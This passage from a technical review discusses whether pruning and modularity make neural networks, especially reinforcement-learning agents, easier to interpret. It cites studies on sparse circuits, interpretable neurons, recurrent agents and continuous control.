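The pruned Pong and grid-world agents mostly avoid this problem because the small network that the researchers examine is the same one that chooses the agent's actions. The problem returns if someone uses masks to extract a circuit from a larger agent.

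#### Modular weights without simpler decisions

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether more modular weights lead to simpler computation in a large vision transformer that classifies images. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the trained model's weights, then retrained it to recover its accuracy. As in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, modularity was measured by comparison with randomly shuffled weights. The gap between the actual and shuffled weights rose from 0.27 in the dense model to 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed and 1.03 with 90% removed.

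Pruning did not make the circuits smaller. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang looked for the smallest set of nodes that could reproduce the model's decisions about that class. These circuits contained 15.0% of the nodes on average in the dense model, and between 0.57 and 0.84 percentage points more in the models pruned by the main method. Circuits for different classes also shared at least as many nodes as in the dense model. The circuits contained fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network.

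This differs from the result of Gao and colleagues, who forced their models to be sparse during training and counted connections instead of nodes. A network pruned after training may keep much of its original computation. The grid-world agents have the penalty for most of their training, so they are closer to Gao and colleagues' models in this respect. But Zhang's result means that a higher modularity score alone wouldn't show that a large agent's decisions had become easier to understand.

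#### Other successors

Later work has looked at units smaller than circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited neuron activity instead of weights in *Sparse Transformer*. In each layer of their small language model, only eight of the 8,192 neurons in the main processing block could be active at once. A second language model wrote a description of each neuron and used it to predict which text would activate that neuron. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. Researchers could test descriptions of policy modules in a similar way, by asking a person or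 a language model to use each description to predict how disabling the module would change the agent's logits.

### What reinforcement learning adds to the problem

These larger models learned from fixed datasets, whereas an agent's data change as its policy improves. Early in training, an agent may rarely get close to its goal, so the penalty shrinks connections that matter only near the goal. Soligo and colleagues reduce this risk by delaying the penalty, but once they prune a weight, it stays at zero. Gao and colleagues' method lets a removed weight return if later updates make it large enough, which could help an agent that is still discovering new situations.

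Small errors also matter more for an agent. If a pruned policy makes a wrong move on 1% of its steps, it has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without one, and each wrong move can lead to situations that it has not learned to handle. A circuit that reproduces most individual decisions may therefore explain the agent's behavior over a whole episode poorly.

The grid-world agents receive horizontal and vertical coordinates as separate numbers, so the input already contains part of the division into modules. An agent that learns from images first has to find the goal in the pixels, and the same visual features then serve both axes. Image classifiers share features too, but an agent's modules also need to stay separate as it moves through new scenes. *BRICKS-WM* (2026) describes a related problem in a model that predicts future images. The model separates the agent from the background,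 because a background module can't work with new agents if its features also encode the old one.

One solution is to leave vision out of the modular part. Delfosse and colleagues give their agents a list of objects and train only the part that makes decisions. When the researchers added noise to the positions and left out 5% of the detections, neural networks trained on such lists learned comparable policies on eight of nine Atari games. A policy network with a connection cost could use the same kind of input, but the object detector would need a separate audit for faults.

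Evidence on recurrent agents is limited. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) found that information was moderately easier to decode from pruned recurrent agents than from fully connected ones, which supports sparsity more than modularity. Ramavarapu and colleagues' spiking agents are both recurrent and modular, but the researchers fixed the agents' communities in advance. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) combines weight sparsity with reinforcement learning, but in small language models.

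Part of the analysis could be easier in continuous control, where an agent might set the force on each joint of a robot, because each joint usually has its own output and these outputs don't compete through a softmax as the grid-world actions do. But moving one joint shifts the others, so a good controller may need the state of the whole body to set any single force. A penalty on connections between joints could then remove the coordination that keeps the robot upright.
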